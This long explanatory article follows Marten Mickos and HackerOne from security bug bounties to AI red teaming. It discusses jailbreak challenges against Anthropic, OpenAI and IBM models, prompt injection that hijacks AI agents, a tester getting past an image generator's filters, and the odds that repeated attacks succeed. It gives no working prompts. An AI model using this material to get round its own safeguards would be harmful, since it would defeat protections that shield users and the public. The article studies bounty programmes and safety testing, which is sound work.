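# Marten Mickos on ethical hackers as an immune system for AI

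## Hackers as the internet's immune system, 2014 to 2020

Marten Mickos is a Finnish software executive who ran the San Francisco company HackerOne from November 2015 to November 2024. HackerOne organises bug bounties, in which its customers invite independent hackers to look for security flaws in their systems and pay for the valid ones. In *Data Security and Bug Bounty Programs* (2018), his testimony to a subcommittee of the US Senate, Mickos called these hackers "truly the immune system of the internet", and from 2023 he wanted them to test AI systems as well. The comparison rests on the claim that enough outsiders searching for long enough will find almost everything wrong with a system.

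Mickos came to security late. He led MySQL, which made an open-source database (one whose code anyone may read and change), from 2001 until Sun Microsystems bought the company for $1 billion in 2008. He then headed the cloud software firm Eucalyptus, which Hewlett-Packard acquired, and he left HP within months of becoming its top cloud executive, according to Darrow's *Serial CEO Marten Mickos Joins HackerOne* (2015). In *Marten Mickos: Why I Joined HackerOne as CEO*, he explained the move by quoting a maxim of the open-source writer Eric Raymond, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." In about 2021, on the Recorded Future podcast *Leaders Make Good News Out of Bad*, he recalled that MySQL had shipped without a password, or with a default one, to make it easy to use, and half-jokingly described his work at HackerOne as repenting for it.

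### How a bug bounty works

The simplest arrangement is a vulnerability disclosure programme, a standing invitation to outsiders to report flaws in a system. Mickos likened it to a neighbourhood watch. If the system's owner also promises money for reports, the programme is called a bug bounty. The owner publishes a list of the systems hackers may test, the rules they must follow and the payments, which rise with the severity of the flaw. Some programmes are open to everyone, while private ones admit only hackers the owner or the platform has invited.

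A hacker then searches for flaws, usually on the live website or app, because those are the flaws a criminal could use. The report goes to triage, where staff check whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and whether anyone has reported it before. The first person to report it gets the bounty, and under most programmes' rules a second finder gets nothing. On Snyk's *Collaborative Security With Marten Mickos*, a podcast from about 2018, Mickos said that when all goes well, one click sends the report to the company's engineers, who repair the code and mark it as fixed. He said the company then changes its libraries or frameworks so that the same kind of flaw stops appearing. White blood cells destroy what they detect, but HackerOne has no part in the repair, so the comparison with an immune system is loose here.

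### From a TED talk to the Senate

Mickos took the comparison from Keren Elazari, an Israeli security expert who gave a TED talk on hackers as the internet's immune system in March 2014, according to SecurityWeek. In a passage quoted in Blue and Green Tomorrow's *TED talks*, Elazari said that hackers who see something broken are "compelled to either exploit it or try and change it", and that either way they force everyone else to fix things. Her comparison therefore includes hackers who do harm.

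Mickos cited the talk in a footnote when he testified on 6 February 2018, but his version was milder. "Hackers are not criminals," he told the senators. He argued that a bounty platform offers criminals nothing because it keeps records on every hacker and rewards only those who follow the rules. He was still using the comparison in May 2020, when he told GeekWire that a bounty is "like a vaccine", agreed that he was more or less selling digital antibodies, and said HackerOne had taken the idea from Elazari. In other interviews between about 2017 and 2021, he used comparisons to popcorn, basketball leagues and firefighters instead.

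Mickos argued to the Senate that outsiders should test systems because criminals attack from outside. He said hackers differ in skill and outlook, so a large crowd of them will stumble on flaws that nobody thought to look for, which he called "the unknown unknowns". Because finding a flaw is partly luck, he argued, each further attempt raises the odds, and over time the result "improves asymptotically towards 100%". He counted more than 160,000 registered hackers and expected over a million within years.

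Mickos gave no formula, but the simplest one that fits his words is easy to write down. Suppose that each attempt finds a particular flaw with probability p, and that there are n independent attempts. All of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a flaw that one attempt in a thousand would find (p = 0.001), this gives a 63% chance of discovery after 1,000 attempts and 99% after 5,000. For a flaw that one attempt in a million would find, the chance is 0.5% after 5,000 attempts and reaches 63% only after a million. With enough attempts, the chance approaches 100% for any flaw with p above zero. An owner would like to know how long it takes to get close to 100%, but that depends on p, which nobody knows for the rare flaws, the ones Mickos cared about most.

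The formula also rests on assumptions left out of the Senate testimony, which dealt mainly with the curve. The attempts must be independent, but hackers who took the same courses and run the same tools will tend to miss the same flaws. The set of flaws must stay fixed, but most companies change their code all the time. And fixes must last, or a flaw that someone has found remains open to attack. Mickos knew this. On the Snyk podcast he compared a bounty programme to popcorn in a microwave, with many pops at first and then fewer, and added that new code brings the flaws back. "We can never reach 100 percent perfection," he had said in Bishop Fox's *Bug Bounties & Beyond*, an interview from about 2017. These remarks don't strictly contradict the formula, because finding every flaw in an unchanging system is different from keeping a changing one secure.

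### What the Pentagon's bounties showed

Mickos drew his best evidence from the US Department of Defense. Its pilot programme, Hack the Pentagon, ran from 18 April to 12 May 2016. More than 250 vetted hackers sent in reports, and 138 of the flaws they reported were valid. The pilot cost $150,000, or about $1,090 per valid flaw. Ash Carter, then Secretary of Defense, said that the usual audit by an outside firm would have cost more than $1 million. Carter compared only the costs and did not say how many flaws such an audit would have found.

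Hack the Army followed in November and December 2016 with 371 eligible participants. They filed 416 reports, the first within five minutes, and 118 (28%) were unique, valid and actionable. In Hack the Air Force, the first report arrived in under a minute, and the hackers found 207 valid flaws.

These good results show that outsiders found real holes in systems whose owner had plenty of money and staff, but they have little bearing on the 100% figure. A flaw found within a minute is an easy one, with a high p, and nobody knew how many hard ones were left. By about 2021 Mickos put the Pentagon's total at 25,000, up from about 3,600 in his testimony. The hackers may have been searching more deeply, or they may have had more systems and newer code to search, and the count alone doesn't show which.

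### Do the finds run out?

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, tested Raymond's maxim on HackerOne's public data, using the dates and amounts of rewards in 35 bounty programmes up to February 2016. Most finds came within weeks of a programme's launch. After that the rate fell roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. On such a curve, week 10 brings about 40% as many finds as week 1, and week 100 about 16%. This decline is slow enough that the running total never levels off. Finds do become less frequent, as in Mickos's popcorn comparison, but in these data they show no sign of running out. Either old flaws that were hard to find or a steady supply of new ones would produce this pattern.

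The study mostly supports Mickos on the size of the crowd. Programmes with twice as many hackers had about 2.1 times as many finds, though this may be partly because companies with many flaws or generous bounties attract more hackers. Each hacker, however, found only a limited number of flaws in any one programme. Maillart and colleagues argued that each hacker has particular skills and habits, finds the flaws these are suited to, and then does better in another programme. They advised programmes to focus on recruiting new hackers rather than keeping those who had done well.

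The same tendency to move on is a problem for older programmes. In the study's simplest regression, each new programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to an existing one. Rewards rose as a programme aged, but an individual's chance of a further find fell faster, so hackers could expect to earn more by moving on. Mickos's remedy was to keep raising the bounty as finds became scarcer, from $5,000 for the most severe flaws to $10,000 and then $20,000. Maillart and colleagues doubted that programmes could sustain such increases in the long run.

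The formula, then, depends on the number of serious attempts on one system, and HackerOne's sign-up figures are a poor guide to that number. In 2020 the company said it had more than 600,000 hackers. Its co-founder Alex Rice told CSO, a security trade publication, that 9,650 users had submitted valid reports in 2019, which is under 2%. The CSO reporter had two of the accounts, one of them forgotten. *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), by the consultancy Trail of Bits, examined an earlier study of 61 HackerOne programmes over 23 months and found that the six most productive hackers, the top 1%, had earned 161 bounties between them. Trail of Bits concluded that companies might as well hire such people as consultants. That advice suits its own business, but the figures come from independent researchers. Mickos was open about the imbalance. He said on the Snyk podcast that some accounts might be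 fake, and he told Worth in about 2019 that earnings form "a very, very sharp pyramid".

*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* (2026), a theoretical paper, models a company and a population of hackers who race to find a single flaw, which each hacker may either report for a bounty or exploit. In the model, the bounty improves security overall, partly because it turns some would-be attackers into helpers. These hackers are closer to Elazari's than to the law-abiding ones in the testimony. But the bounty can also spur the remaining attackers to try harder, and a larger crowd can make the programme less worthwhile for the company that pays for it. These results are theoretical, not measured, and they assume there is only one flaw to find.

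### Law and silence

Mickos closed his testimony by asking Congress to change the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. He considered it too vague and out of date, and wanted Congress to remove criminal penalties for actions that do no harm to consumers. He said people who look for flaws in good faith and report them should face no legal risk. He also asked for a single national law on data breaches to replace the patchwork of state laws, with a definition of "breach" that does not cover good-faith disclosure programmes. Finally, he asked Congress to encourage every company to open a channel for reports. These requests fit his main argument, because hackers who fear prosecution won't look for flaws.

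Companies can offer some of that protection themselves through a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or prosecute hackers who keep to the rules. CSO found that PayPal offered this only to people who reported through its private programme on HackerOne, whose terms forbade them to publish anything without PayPal's written approval. PayPal also kept the "sole discretion" to decide who had complied. Katie Moussouris, formerly HackerOne's chief policy officer, called what the platforms had done to disclosure a "perversion". She argued that making silence a condition of reporting breaks the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, which she co-wrote.

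Rice answered that HackerOne's disclosure product allows customers to follow the standard, and that starting with a private programme is right for some organisations. He said the company discourages customers from threatening hackers and will remove those who do. He also said that every disclosure programme on HackerOne permits some form of disclosure, but the PayPal terms seem to contradict this.

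Secrecy matters here because the formula counts only the flaws found, and an owner who has bought a hacker's silence can leave a flaw open. Jonathan Leitschuh, who found a serious flaw in the Zoom videoconferencing app, turned down a bounty from a rival of Mickos's platform because it came with a non-disclosure agreement. He gave Zoom 90 days and published when it had not shipped a fix. Zoom then repaired the flaw amid bad press. According to *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* (Schneier on Security, 2025), giving owners time in this way remains a good idea "only as long as full disclosure is the threat". Mickos had come to a similar view. He said on the Snyk podcast that he used to think outsiders should keep quiet if an owner ignored a report, but now believed that publishing was in society's interest, a position that is hard to reconcile with some of the contracts on his own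 platform.

### Who pays and who earns

*Bounty Everything* (Ellis and Stevens, 2022) draws on interviews with hackers about their working lives and describes bounty hunting as piecework, in which companies take the finds but withhold the job security and access that their own security staff have. Veena Dubal, a labour law scholar, went further and told CSO that bounty hunters should at least get the minimum wage, overtime and unemployment insurance. Rice replied, "Finders are not employees." Mickos had described the work to the Senate as meaningful and open to anyone with the drive, and he thought it fair that a customer pays nothing when a hacker finds nothing.

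However, the method depends on unpaid effort. For the flaw with p = 0.001, the 99% chance of finding it comes from 5,000 attempts. On average, five of those would succeed if the flaw stayed open, but the rules pay only one hacker. Nearly all the searching that makes the owner safe earns nothing. This would matter less if money were not a main motive for hackers. Mickos cited a HackerOne survey in which profit was only the fourth most common motive, but an academic study, *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023), found that hunters rated rewards and learning as the most important benefits.

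HackerOne stood to gain from almost everything Mickos recommended to the Senate. According to Darrow, it charged a 20% fee in 2015 on the bounties its customers paid. Those bounties had by then reached nearly $5 million, so its share would have been about $1 million. If Congress encouraged companies to open channels for reports, those that did would be likely customers. Laurens Van Houtven, a security consultant, told CSO that HackerOne even profits from bad reports, because it sells the triage that weeds them out. Rice denied this and said the company had every incentive to make triage pleasant for everyone involved.

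Soon after the hearing, Mickos predicted in *Mr. Chairman, we need hackers!* that bounties would total $100 million by the end of 2020. HackerOne announced that it had reached that sum that year, with 170,000 vulnerabilities found. Mickos also estimated that the breaches prevented would have cost up to a hundred times as much as the bounties, but did not show how he arrived at that figure.

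## Mickos extends the argument to AI, 2021 to 2024

In the summer of 2021, HackerOne handled a bounty for finding bias rather than security flaws. Twitter, one of its early customers, offered prizes to outsiders who could show that its photo-cropping software was biased. Such bias is a safety harm, meaning harmful behaviour by an AI system that can occur without a breach. Nobody had broken into Twitter's software, and it worked as its engineers had built it.

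### Twitter's bias bounty

In September 2020, a doctoral student named Colin Madland posted that Twitter's image previews favoured his own white face over that of a Black colleague. Thousands of users then ran their own tests. Twitter researchers Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) explained the cause in *Image Cropping on Twitter*. The cropping software used a model that predicts saliency, or how strongly each part of a picture draws the eye. It scored each point on a grid laid over the picture, then trimmed the height or width to keep the highest-scoring point in view.

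To measure bias, Yee and colleagues joined photographs of two celebrities side by side, 10,000 pairs for each comparison, and recorded which photograph contained the highest-scoring point. An unbiased model would favour each group about half the time, but this one favoured white women over Black men in 63.5% of pairs. It strongly favoured women over men, and favoured white people over Black people to a lesser degree. Vanian (2021), in *Why Microsoft and Twitter are turning to bug bounties to fix their A.I.*, reported that the tool tended to crop women out, but Twitter's figures show the opposite. The racial result depended on the scoring method. When the researchers scored each photograph separately, the model favoured Black men over white men.

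In May 2021 Twitter published these findings and stopped cropping ordinary photographs in its mobile app. But the study had covered only gender and two racial groups, and Kyra Yee, who co-wrote it, considered it limited in scope. Twitter therefore held a contest with the DEF CON hacker conference from 30 July to 6 August. Twitter (2021) gave entrants the model and the cropping code and asked them to assess a harm using their own approach, with both measurements and qualitative argument. Anyone with a HackerOne account could enter. Twitter kept the contest separate from its security bounty and warned that it would close any bias report sent there by mistake.

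Scoring the entries was the hard part. In security, Yee told Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), "you can either hack into something or you can't", whereas people disagree about what is harmful and what is fair. The scores depended on the type of harm, the damage and the number of users affected, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021).

One entrant's estimate of her own grade gives an idea of the arithmetic. Verő, in *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, compared photographs from low-income and high-income homes and found that the crop tended to land on poor families' rooms but on rich families' belongings. She gave herself 20 points for stereotyping, 20 for under-representation, 15 for erasure and 8 for harm to reputation, which makes 63. She then multiplied this by the sum of five factors, for damage, affected users, likelihood,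 justification and clarity:

63 × (1.2 + 1.3 + 1.3 + 1.0 + 1.5) = 396.9

Every number in the sum is a judgement, so the decimal place means little. In this example, clarity counts for more than the number of people affected. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected to basing rewards on the number of people affected at all. They told Tech Brew that small groups often suffer the worst harms, and that the scheme would discourage research on, for example, bias against trans people.

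Twitter had eight entries a few hours before the deadline and about 32 by the next morning. The five prizes came to $7,000, and four judges gave the first, worth $3,500, to Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student at the Swiss university EPFL. He generated realistic faces with a computer-vision model, varied their features and compared the saliency scores. The Next Web's *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) reported that the higher-scoring faces were slim, young and smooth-skinned, with light or warm skin and stereotypically feminine features. Other entrants found that the software sometimes cropped out people with grey hair or in wheelchairs, and that it favoured Latin script over Arabic. Kulynych said he had not had enough time for rigour, but he thought early hints of a harm were better than waiting years for proof.

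The contest supports Mickos's case for a varied crowd. In a week, a few dozen entrants found biases that Twitter's researchers had not examined. There is less evidence that they made anything safer, because Twitter had already withdrawn the software from most of its mobile previews. Twitter wrote in its review, *Sharing Learnings From the First Algorithmic Bias Bounty Challenge* (2021), that the decision to crop "is best made by people". So its main remedy was to rely less on the model, which it had decided to do before the contest began.

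### What Mickos wrote about AI

Mickos took up the subject in *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge in Cybersecurity*, a HackerOne essay he signed as chief executive, which the company dates to 5 December 2023. He quoted Craig Martell, the US Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, who had said at DEF CON that year, "I need hackers everywhere to tell us how this stuff breaks." Martell was talking about AI systems in use. Mickos offered his company's hackers for the job and gave two examples of what they had done. He called this work AI red teaming, which means trying to make an AI system misbehave to find its weaknesses.

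The first example was an exercise "two years ago" to find algorithmic bias at a leading social media platform. Mickos did not name the customer, but this was almost certainly the Twitter contest. *An Emerging Playbook for AI Red Teaming With HackerOne*, by Rice, Sherrets and Prins, describes that contest as a bias review that the company organised in 2021, so the year, subject and kind of customer all match, although Twitter had called it a bounty and not red teaming. The second example was still going on when Mickos wrote. Testers were trying to get an image generator to produce "unacceptable content", and he called the results "prompt and impressive" without giving figures.

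He also recommended that companies building software with AI start with advice on secure design and an audit of the source code. When they deploy the software, and regularly afterwards, they should commission AI red teaming and a penetration test, in which hired testers attack a system within an agreed scope. He said a continuous bug bounty would then "provide superior results over time". This resembles his Senate testimony, but he no longer said that the result approaches 100%.

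Mickos went further in a podcast interview for the HumanX technology conference, recorded while he was still chief executive. According to the conference's written summary, which mostly paraphrases him, he said that "evil empires" might misuse AI but that the greatest risks often came from organisations' own oversights. He blamed many vulnerabilities on inadequate internal testing and recommended red teaming to find unintended behaviour and bias. He said a company with 90 days to work out an AI security strategy should start by red teaming the AI tools it already has, and should keep its established security practices.

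Image cropping can be biased without any attacker, so Mickos's Senate argument about criminals is much weaker here. The remaining reason to use outsiders is that they notice what insiders miss, and the Twitter contest supports this.

Mickos said that HackerOne tests AI for bias and unacceptable content, and that red teaming belongs beside penetration testing at deployment. He did not say that harmful outputs should go through the whole bounty process, with a standing invitation, payment by severity and a fix at the end, so summarizing his position as "treat safety harms like security bugs" would be an inference. The continuous bounties in his plan may have been meant only for security flaws. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Cohen, treated the two separately in *Unlocking Trust in AI*, recommending bounties for the security of AI systems and "algorithmic bias reviews" for biased or undesirable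 outputs.

Mickos compared hackers to an immune system for the internet, but the comparison does not appear in the 2023 essay. Calling them an immune system for AI is a further inference that combines two of his statements, made more than five years apart.

### How HackerOne changed the bounty

Rice, Sherrets and Prins, who all worked at HackerOne, wrote that bounties had proved effective for security flaws but that AI safety "requires a new approach". Their method starts with a threat model, an account of what could go wrong with a particular application and for whom. An image generator on a social network and a chatbot that gives medical advice need different threat models. Testers also have to know what the system is for and which safeguards it has to tell a harmful output from an acceptable one.

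Rice and colleagues found that teams of 15 to 25 testers worked best, over 15 to 60 days, though a few customers chose testing with no end date. Most of the testing was private because the findings were sensitive. Since testers may have to look at offensive or disturbing material, HackerOne asked for explicit consent, accepted only adults, and recommended regular mental health support and breaks.

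HackerOne also changed how it paid testers, combining a fixed fee for taking part with rewards for specific results. The fee pays for searches that find nothing, which ordinary bounties leave unpaid. It may also make testers more willing to share ideas, and Rice and colleagues thought collaboration mattered more here than in most security testing.

A team of 20 brings fewer perspectives than the open crowd of thousands described in the Senate testimony, and it stops searching when its contract ends. But one attempt on an image generator can take no more effort than typing a sentence, so a small team can make many. Those attempts are not independent, however, because each tester will tend to reuse the same few tricks.

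In one exercise for an unnamed customer, 18 testers made 26 valid findings in the first 24 hours and more than 100 in two weeks. The rate fell to about six a day after the first day. Mickos had compared this early rush to popcorn, but two weeks is too short to show whether the findings would have run out. In another case, a tester got past protections meant to stop a model from drawing swastikas. Rice and colleagues wrote that the model was "now far more resilient" against this, but did not say how anyone had measured it.

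### The Snap exercise

HackerOne's fullest account of the method in use concerns Snap, the company behind Snapchat, and appears in HackerOne's *The Ultimate Guide to Managing Ethical and Security Risks in AI*. Snap may well be the unnamed customer with the image generator in Mickos's essay. Snap was about to release its first text-to-image product and wanted to know whether its safeguards would stop harmful images. Companies like Snap had until then looked for risk mainly in patterns of user behaviour, but Snap now wanted to find the rare cases in which flaws in the model itself would let an inappropriate image through.

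Snap's safety team drew up eight categories of harmful imagery, including violence, sex, self-harm and eating disorders, and described in detail the pictures it considered harmful to young people. With HackerOne, it then set up a "capture the flag" exercise, a security training format in which players win by reaching set targets, in this case the forbidden pictures. Snap and HackerOne chose 21 testers from around the world, partly because cultures differ on what counts as harmful imagery, and adjusted the bounties during the exercise to keep the testers interested. Ilana Arbisser, who led the technical work on AI safety at Snap, told Security Informed that her team had not seen the format used on image generators before.

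Fixing the targets in advance solved much of the scoring problem that Twitter had faced, because a picture either fitted the description or did not. But it gave up a useful feature of the Twitter contest, which had let entrants choose which harm to look for. Several chose one that Twitter had not studied. Snap's bounties drew testers towards dangers the company had already thought of, so they were good for testing known safeguards but poor for finding Mickos's "unknown unknowns".

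HackerOne presents the result as a set of benchmarks that other social media companies can use. Its guide does not include the number of forbidden pictures the testers obtained, or the success rate of the same attempts after Snap made changes.

### What the early totals show

Between January 2023 and early 2024, more than 200 hackers submitted over 1,200 AI safety and security findings and earned over $230,000 in bounties, according to HackerOne figures reported by Security Informed. That is roughly $190 a finding, or $1,150 a hacker over about a year. The Pentagon's first bounty program cost far more per flaw, but that figure covers the whole pilot, while HackerOne's covers only bounties and probably excludes the fixed fees.

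These totals measure activity. They combine security flaws with harmful outputs and omit severity, so a stolen password and a tasteless picture could each count as one finding. They also don't show how many findings led to a fix. Even a fix may achieve little, because a filter that blocks one request for a forbidden picture can let through the same request in other words. To show that harm had fallen, a company would need to repeat the testers' attempts after the fix, add new ones, and compare the success rates. Better still, it could track how often ordinary users saw harmful outputs before and after the fix.

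HackerOne (2024) reported that its penetration testing and AI red teaming business had grown 200% over 12 months. It gave the figure on 3 September, when it announced that Kara Sprague would succeed Mickos. Sprague came from the technology company F5 and took over on 4 November.

Mickos wrote in his retirement notice, *HackerOne's Next Stage of Growth*, that AI was bringing "an industry phase shift" that would "catapult HackerOne forward", and that the next chief executive would have to commit to many more years. He did not expect AI to replace the hackers. In NYSE's *HackerOne CEO Marten Mickos on Outmatching Cybercriminals* (2024), he said that humans stand "a level above AI". He planned to remain on the board, and HackerOne said he would also advise on strategy and stay an active voice in the industry. A single news search found no statement by him on AI testing after he stepped down,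 but it could easily have missed a talk or a post.

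## Are harmful AI outputs like security bugs? The dispute from 2022 to 2026

When Mickos offered HackerOne's testers to AI companies in December 2023, OpenAI's bug bounty was eight months old and did not pay for harmful outputs because, OpenAI said, they can't be fixed the way an engineer fixes a bug. If that is right, outsiders may still find many harmful outputs, but the later steps of a bounty, from grading to repair, won't work as they do for security bugs.

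### Five points of comparison

A typical software vulnerability suits a bounty well. It is a discrete mistake in the code, other people can reproduce it, and security staff roughly agree on how serious it is. Engineers can usually repair it without breaking anything else, then repeat the attack to check the fix. The table compares it with a jailbreak (in which a user gets round a model's safeguards), a biased output (such as Twitter's photo crops) and a harmful answer to an ordinary question.

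| | Software vulnerability | Jailbreak | Biased output | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete? | Usually one mistake in the code | One wording among many that work | A pattern across many outputs | Perhaps just part of a normal error rate |
| Reproducible? | Usually every time | Some of the time | Only as a statistic | Some of the time |
| Agreed severity? | Roughly | Draft scales only | Disputed | Depends on who asks and why |
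| Repair without side effects? | Usually | Often blocks harmless requests | May shift the bias elsewhere | May make the model less useful |
| Shown to be fixed? | Repeat the attack | Measure a lower success rate | Measure again for each group | Measure a lower error rate |

Two entries in the AI Incident Database concern lawyers who filed court briefs citing cases that a chatbot had invented. Nobody had attacked the chatbot. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) asked whether such harm reflected only the system's known failure rate or a deeper problem. One example can't settle that, so the person reporting the problem has to put many similar questions to the system. McGregor and colleagues compared judging the results to a small peer review.

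Harmful outputs are also harder to reproduce than security bugs, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and the same prompt can succeed once and then fail. OpenAI's 2026 rules require an attack to work at least half the time if it uses planted text to hijack another person's AI agent (a program that acts for its user, for example by browsing the web). *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a forum post from 2026, objects that this threshold is far too high, since one successful jailbreak may be all a terrorist group needs. The objection is sound for hijacking, since an attack that works 10% of the time, planted where 1,000 agents will read it, would hijack about 100 of them. The threshold saves triage staff from chasing flukes, but a researcher could run more trials to show that a 10% success rate is not a fluke.

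People also disagree about severity. In June 2026 the US government cut off access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) attribute the cutoff to an alleged narrow jailbreak for cyberattacks. Anthropic answered that nobody had shown it a worrying jailbreak of that kind that led to a harmful result. The next month it published a draft severity scale from 0 to 4 and acknowledged that no agreed scale existed.

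Under the draft, graders add up scores for how much a jailbreak gives attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores 0 overall. Anthropic's example is a model tricked into finding Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021 if no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak scores 0.

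Repairs can also cause problems. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that check what users type and what the model writes. The prototype refused too many harmless questions. A later version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7%. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38%, which was not statistically significant. For Fable 5, Anthropic knowingly chose a stricter setting that blocks many harmless security questions. Software patches sometimes break things too, so on this point AI repairs and software patches differ only in degree.

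A bigger difference is in proving that a fix works. Anthropic could show only that fewer of the attacks it had tried got through. In December 2025, UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reported that safeguards had improved, but that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, could still get round those of every system it tested.

### Objections and replies

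In early 2022, researchers at the Algorithmic Justice League noted in a report, *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?*, that Twitter, the games company Rockstar and others had extended bounties beyond security, although hardly anyone had examined when this works for algorithmic harm. They did not reject the idea, and in *Neither Band-Aids nor Silver Bullets*, a talk on the same research, Francois and Costanza-Chock (2022) discussed how bounties could help people discover, disclose and redress such harms. Redress is the hardest of these for a bounty to provide, because the money goes to the person who finds the bias rather than to, for example, someone who was refused a loan because of it.

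In April 2023, OpenAI objected that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", in bug bounty rules quoted in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*. The company paid $200 to $6,500 for most security flaws, with a maximum of $20,000. It asked people who got ChatGPT to explain "how to do bad things" to report it on a separate form, and didn't pay for those reports.

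The best answer to OpenAI is that a developer can repair a whole class of jailbreaks at once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have both broken AI safeguards, point out that some methods need only a few examples to repair a class. Anthropic's drop from 86% to 4.4% is evidence that such repairs can work, though it does not refute OpenAI's point about individual jailbreaks. Katie Moussouris, by then head of Luta Security, criticised OpenAI for forbidding researchers to publish what they reported. She had made much the same complaint about the bounty platforms.

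*AI security risks are in the spotlight* (Goldman, 2025) reported in February 2025 that Sven Cattell, who founded the AI Village at DEF CON, had called red teaming "B.S." He argued that a small team, even at Microsoft or a government institute, will always miss some use of a general-purpose model. He called these gaps "unknown unknowns", a term Mickos had used in the Senate, and his remedy was also close to Mickos's. He wanted companies and outsiders to disclose, share and fix AI flaws together, as they do in security. His criticism therefore applies much more to HackerOne's small private teams than to the open crowd Mickos described in his Senate testimony. A crowd will also miss things, because a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses to check.

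Google had set limits similar to OpenAI's. Its criteria for AI bug reports (Google, 2023) excluded harmful answers that people could already find online. In October 2025 it opened a dedicated AI bounty with rewards of up to $20,000 that excluded jailbreaks, prompt injections (planted text that hijacks a model) and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. An attack on a Google AI product still qualifies if it changes a victim's account or leaks private data. Google said a bounty was not "the right format" for content problems and asked users to report them inside its products.

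Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those reporting tools. Users can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but Google doesn't acknowledge the report. They can also file a legal complaint, which Google doesn't promise to act on. Neither form has room to describe the method behind a jailbreak, which an engineer would need to know. These tools are a poor substitute for a bounty, though Google may be right that a bounty is the wrong format.

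### What the programmes produced

In August 2024 DEF CON tried a different kind of report when 495 hackers spent two days looking for "flaws" in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A flaw meant unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope, so each report had to show that OLMo contradicted its documentation. The organisers had made contradictions easier to find by writing claims that no model could live up to. Their software logged every prompt and answer so that hackers couldn't submit only the failures.

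The hackers filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. Judges sent most reports back, typically because they contained one successful prompt and no evidence of a wider failure. To keep people interested, the judges added a $50 payment for striking single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic failures. Hackers then submitted many single jailbreaks, and the judges ended the $50 payment at the end of the first day. This frustrated one security engineer, but after several talks with the judges he produced evidence of systematic failures and earned $2,350, almost a third of the total paid.

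Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The Allen Institute responded by stating in the documentation that the model was not for legal advice. McGregor and colleagues, several of whom work there, wrote that this makes harm much less likely among responsible users. But the model had not changed, so anyone who skipped the documentation was no safer. The judges also found that they had mistakenly set up OLMo's safety filter to ask the model to refuse when it should have blocked the answer outright. That mistake was isolated and had an obvious fix, so some safety harms have causes much like ordinary bugs.

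Anthropic chose a narrower target, the universal jailbreak, which is a single method that gets a model to answer a whole list of forbidden questions. In its first test of the filters, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get ten such answers for a reward of up to $15,000, but nobody succeeded. In February 2025, Anthropic and HackerOne ran a week-long public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000.

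The challenge supports Mickos's argument from numbers, because the holes appeared only after thousands of hours of searching. It also had the problem of unpaid effort that he faces. Payments averaged about $15 per hour of testing, but nearly all the participants earned nothing. The participants had two advantages over real criminals. An automatic grader immediately told them whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left its filters unchanged all week. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* credits the variety of techniques with strengthening Claude's protections, but gives no success rates from before and after a repair. That May, Anthropic ran another bounty with HackerOne, offering up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated system it had not yet released, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new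 bug bounty program*.

IBM offered up to $100,000 in total for jailbreaks of its Granite models, again through HackerOne and by invitation. Testers had to jailbreak the models while a filter, Granite Guardian, was on, because IBM expects businesses to run them that way. IBM planned to use the successful attacks to generate training data for later models. Before the testers began, IBM said that jailbreaks in HarmBench, a standard set of tests, succeeded against this combination only 0.03% of the time.

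But repetition helps attackers as much as it helps Mickos's hackers. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.0003 and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 10,000 succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.95

Anthropic's participants held 30 times that many chats in a week. Real attempts are not independent, and 0.03% is an average over many requests, some of which may never get through. A business can also notice thousands of failed attempts and close the account, but it can't do this to someone who downloads Granite for free and runs it without the filter. IBM's bounty therefore tests how well businesses can protect their own systems, and shows little about what a determined attacker could do with the model alone.

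### Did OpenAI change its position?

By 2026 OpenAI was paying for reports of some safety harms. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to all five of its questions on biological dangers. OpenAI vetted applicants and required them to keep their prompts, the model's answers and their findings confidential. In July OpenAI (2026) made this an ongoing private programme, starting with its newer model GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000.

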